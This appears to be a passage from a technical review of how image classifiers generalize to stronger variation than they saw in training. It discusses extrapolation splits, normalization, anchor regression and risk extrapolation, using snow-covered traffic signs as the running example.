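Here $w_0$ and $w_T$ are the weights before and after training, and $\ell_j$ is the loss on training image $x_j$. The kernel $K_t(x, x_j)$ is large when changing the weights affects the outputs for $x$ and $x_j$ in similar ways. If a blizzard image has a kernel value of zero with every training image throughout training, the network's output for that image stays at its random starting value. A stop sign in heavy snow could still have a large kernel value with a clear stop sign, because the kernel does not measure how similar their pixels are.

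### Recombined, interpolated and extrapolated factors

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, tested 17 approaches to learning from images by training more than 2,000 models. Some approaches used no labels, some used labels, and some started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet. The four datasets show simple flat shapes (dSprites), objects in a room (Shapes3D), generated faces (CelebGlow) and real objects on a robot arm (MPI3D). Each image has known factors, such as size, position or colour, and the model has to predict their values.

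The researchers split the images in four ways, each time using about 30% for training. A random split is the reference. In the recombination split, each value appears in training, but some combinations do not. In the interpolation split, the test images contain values from gaps within the training range. In the extrapolation split, the test images contain values above a threshold, such as the two largest of six sizes.

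The table shows ResNet-50's scores, which are $R^2$ values times 100. A score of 100 means perfect prediction, 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting a factor's average, and a negative score means they are worse than that.

| Dataset | Random | Recombined | Interpolated | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 92.7 | 56.5 | 82.1 | 56.9 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 62.8 |
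| CelebGlow | 99.3 | 79.5 | 89.3 | 48.6 |
| MPI3D | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| MPI3D, pre-trained | 99.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |

Without pre-training, ResNet-50 interpolated better than it extrapolated on all four datasets, though only slightly on MPI3D. Pre-training raised its extrapolation score on MPI3D by 32 points. But on computer-generated images of the same robot scenes, the score was 11.2 with pre-training and 14.9 without it, so the benefit may not be dependable.

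When a factor exceeded the training range, models tended to predict a value inside that range, closer to the training average than the true value. A model trained on small and medium objects therefore underestimates the size of large ones. Schott and colleagues traced the problem to the models' internal representations. When they gave a small network the true factor values as inputs, it output them accurately even beyond the training range, with scores above 99.

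These results are less discouraging for sign classification than they first appear, because a sign classifier only has to identify the sign, which is familiar from training even when the amount of snow is new. In a separate test with only one factor out of range, models still predicted the other factors nearly as well as on the random split, although the scores varied more. That result may not carry over to snow, because snow can cover the sign, whereas making an object larger usually leaves its colour visible.

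### Features that do not depend on severity

An example shows when robustness should carry over. Suppose a linear predictor puts a weight of 0.3 on a feature that snow shifts by $s$. Each prediction then changes by $0.3s$. If the predictor's other errors average zero and do not depend on the shift, its expected squared error rises by $0.09s^2$.

| Shift $s$ | Added error, weight 0.3 | Added error, weight 0 |
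|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 |

A predictor that gives the feature zero weight is equally accurate at every severity, including those absent from training. Training on mild shifts does not necessarily produce that weight. For example, if the feature reduces other errors by 0.2, keeping it is worthwhile at $s = 1$ but harmful at $s = 3$.

Sometimes a developer can remove the dependence on severity by design. For example, uniform haze with opacity $a$ and grey level $g$ turns an image $x$ into $(1-a)x + ag$. Subtracting each image's average pixel value and dividing by its standard deviation gives the same result as for the clear image at any opacity below 100%, apart from rounding and camera noise. Real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, so the correction would only be approximate on a street, but it would still be a simple baseline for the haze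 images in CURE-TSR.

Aguilar and colleagues found a large benefit from a similar step on microscope images of lymph nodes. They trained a classifier on images from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, which stained its samples differently. Standardizing each colour channel of each image raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.754 to 0.987, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same principle applies here, although a different hospital is not a more severe level of the same variation.

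Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, tested the idea by having a network complete visual analogies between squares that differed in size, brightness or position. They trained the network on small, dim squares in one corner, then tested it on five sets of values increasingly far from the training range. A normalization step subtracted the average over the four squares in each analogy and divided by their spread, so sizes of 2, 4, 3 and 5 became identical to sizes of 32, 34, 33 and 35. Normalization improved extrapolation considerably, but it suits tasks that depend only on relative values.

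No simple formula removes snow from an image, so a developer has to try to train the classifier to ignore it. Anchor regression and risk extrapolation are two general methods for this, and both rest on explicit assumptions about the stronger variation.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, increase the penalty for errors that vary with a recorded source of variation, which they call the anchor $A$. For snow, the anchor could be the severity level. Write $r = y - x^\top b$ for the error of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, and $P_A r$ for the part of that error that a linear function of $A$ can predict. Anchor regression minimizes

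$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_A r)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big]$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary least squares. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to errors that rise or fall with the anchor.

Their main theorem states that this objective equals the worst expected squared error over a set of shifts. These shifts follow the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and their squared size is at most $\gamma$ times the average in training. Choosing $\gamma = 9$ therefore minimizes the worst-case error for shifts up to three times as strong as those in training. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes the same correspondence and notes that the anchor is typically unavailable in the test data.

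Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an anchor that equals 1 or −1. A hidden variable $H$ affects both the input and the target:

$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}$$

All the noise terms and $H$ have variance 1. At test time, a fixed shift $t$ replaces $A$. The best coefficient on $X$ works out to $(\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$, and the predictor's error then contains the shift with a weight of $2/(\gamma+2)$. These expected squared errors follow:

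| $\gamma$ | Weight on the shift | $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=2.24$ | $t=3$ | $t=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least squares) | 0.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 7.22 | 10.33 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 4.76 | 5.33 |
| Infinite | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

At $\gamma = 5$, the guarantee covers shifts up to $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. Anchor regression is worse than least squares at the training strength of $t = 1$ and better from about 1.5 upwards. Complete insensitivity to the shift helps only beyond about 3.5.

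The results in Robey's thesis show a similar pattern, with a small average loss one level above the training range and a larger gain at level 5. The small loss may therefore be part of a tradeoff for robustness to stronger variation.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that snow only partly meets. The variables must follow linear equations, the variation must act by adding a shift to them, and the stronger shift must point in a direction already present in training. A snowflake that covers a digit replaces part of the image instead of adding a shift to it. The assumptions might hold better for a network's internal features. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) also mentions an extension to nonlinear regression.

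Reaching level 5 would also require a large $\gamma$. If levels 0, 1 and 2 are equally common and equally spaced, the training levels have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2/3. Level 5 is four steps from the mean, so $\gamma$ must be at least $16/(2/3) = 24$.

A developer can compute anchor regression by multiplying the anchor-explained part of each input and target by $\sqrt{\gamma}$, then applying least squares to the modified data. This exaggerates the observed variation, much like increasing the haze that a generator produces. *Anchor Data Augmentation* (2023) applies this idea to data augmentation.

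### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) assumes that test conditions differ from training conditions in the same way that training conditions differ from one another, only more so. The method divides the training data into groups, which could be snow levels, and computes the average loss $R_e$ of each group. It then extends the trend between groups by allowing negative weights:

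$$\max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\; \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}} \; \sum_e \lambda_e R_e$$

If $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, the maximum is the loss of the worst group. If $\lambda_{\min} = -1$ and there are three groups, the worst group gets a weight of 3 and the others get −1 each. The following invented losses show the effect of these weights.

| Classifier | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Sum | Extrapolated loss |
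|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flat | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

Standard training selects the steep classifier because its total loss is lower, while risk extrapolation selects the flat one. Applying the weights −1, −1 and 3 to the levels themselves gives $-0 - 1 + 6 = 5$, so the last column is the loss each classifier would have at level 5 if its loss kept rising in a straight line.

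A simpler version adds a penalty on the variance of the group losses, $\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m) + \sum_e R_e$. The paper found this version more stable and more effective.

Whether robustness carries over to heavier snow depends mostly on the assumption that loss changes in a straight line with severity. Weighting the groups changes how much each training image counts, but adds no blizzard images. The method can therefore flatten the trend across levels 0 to 2, but the loss may still jump at level 3, when flakes begin to cover the digits.

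The method also works poorly when some groups are inherently harder to classify. If level 2 snow hides a few signs completely, no classifier can make its loss on level 2 images as low as its loss on clear images. The easiest way to equalize the losses is then to do worse on clear images. The paper acknowledges this weakness, and its theorems assume that the target is equally predictable for all inputs.

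Its experiments give mixed support. In one, colour predicted a digit's class well in both training groups, but the relation was reversed in testing. Standard training scored 17.1% and the variance version 68.7%, but some scores in this comparison came from settings tuned on the test set. On DomainBed, a benchmark suite, settings were chosen using only the training groups, and standard training scored 52.0% on coloured digits and the variance version 52.1%. The two were also within a point of each other on three photographic and artistic datasets. A test with snow levels as groups would be easy to run on CURE-TSR.

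### Competing explanations for the gains

Learned variation models raised accuracy in heavy snow in several experiments, but the reason is unclear. There are at least three candidates:

- **Ignoring the variation.** Training on generated light snow reduced the classifier's reliance on features that snow changes.
- **Stronger variation than expected.** The generator already produced heavier snow than its training images contained.
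- **General regularization.** The extra images discouraged overfitting, and any sufficiently varied images would have had the same effect.

Filtering the generated images by severity would isolate the second explanation. The researcher trains a severity estimator on real images at all levels, replaces every generated image that it rates above level 2 with a milder one, and retrains the classifier. If the gain disappears, it came from the heavier snow. The estimator has to train on the reserved levels too, because one trained only on levels 0 to 2 would probably rate heavier snow as level 2 or below, much as the models of Schott and colleagues underestimated the size of large objects. Because the test uses the reserved levels, it should come after all other decisions.

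To test whether regularization explains the gain in heavy snow, a researcher can replace the snow generator with one for an unrelated change, such as loss of colour. The number of generated images and their average effect on the classifier's features should stay the same. If the gain remains, it does not depend on training with generated snow. Robey's thesis already includes generators for five kinds of variation, so the test would need little new work.

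The remaining explanation predicts a specific change inside the classifier. With CURE-TSR's matched images, a researcher can measure how far level 5 snow moves an image's features, compared with the typical distance between the features of different signs. The same measurement with haze serves as a control. The test should use the classifier from the filter test, to rule out heavier generated snow as an explanation.

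| Explanation | After the filter | After the swap | Features after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the variation | Gain remains | Gain disappears | Steadier in snow, not in haze |
| Stronger generated snow | Gain disappears | Gain disappears | Little change |
| General regularization | Gain remains | Gain remains | Equally steadier in both |

More than one explanation may hold, in which case the gain would shrink without disappearing.

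Existing evidence gives some reason to doubt regularization. Schott and colleagues added random erasing, noise, shearing and blur to training, but average extrapolation did not improve significantly. Varying the strength of regularization in one network did not help either. In a control similar to the swap, Aguilar and colleagues applied a fixed random colour change to the microscope images, and the AUC fell from 0.754 to 0.631. These experiments used tasks other than sign classification, so they cannot replace the swap.

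The generator in Robey's thesis may have added snow to images that were already snowy, so it is harder to rule out that it produced stronger snow. However, the rain result in which milder training did better suggests that producing strong variation is not enough for robustness.

### When the image no longer shows its label

All these methods assume that the information needed to identify the sign is still in the image. If a share $q$ of the signs is completely hidden and the 14 types are equally common, no classifier can be expected to exceed an accuracy of

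$$(1-q) + \frac{q}{14}$$

When 20% of signs are hidden, the best possible accuracy is 81.4%. Partial covering can also limit accuracy. If snow hides the only digit that distinguishes two equally common speed limits, the best possible accuracy on those images is 50%.

Haze removes information more gradually. At 99% opacity, an edge of 50 pixel levels shrinks to half a level, and rounding may erase it. Standardizing the image restores the contrast of whatever is left, but it amplifies camera noise by the same factor.

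Errors caused by lost information can look like a failure to extrapolate. In dSprites, a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so the image does not show which rotation produced it. When Schott and colleagues limited the rotations to less than 90 degrees, a simple convolutional network's score rose from 82.3 to 100.0 on the random split and from 57.7 to 78.4 on extrapolation. The limit also changed the extrapolation test somewhat, but the ambiguity probably caused some of the original shortfall.

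The same question applies to CURE-TSR. On level 5 snow, MRT scored only two to three points lower when trained on generated snow of severity 2 than when trained on severity 5. If the generated heavy snow is realistic, training on mild snow explains only a small part of the remaining errors. The rest would come from signs hidden by the snow or from the limits of a four-layer classifier. Training reference classifiers of two sizes on real level 5 images would help separate these causes.
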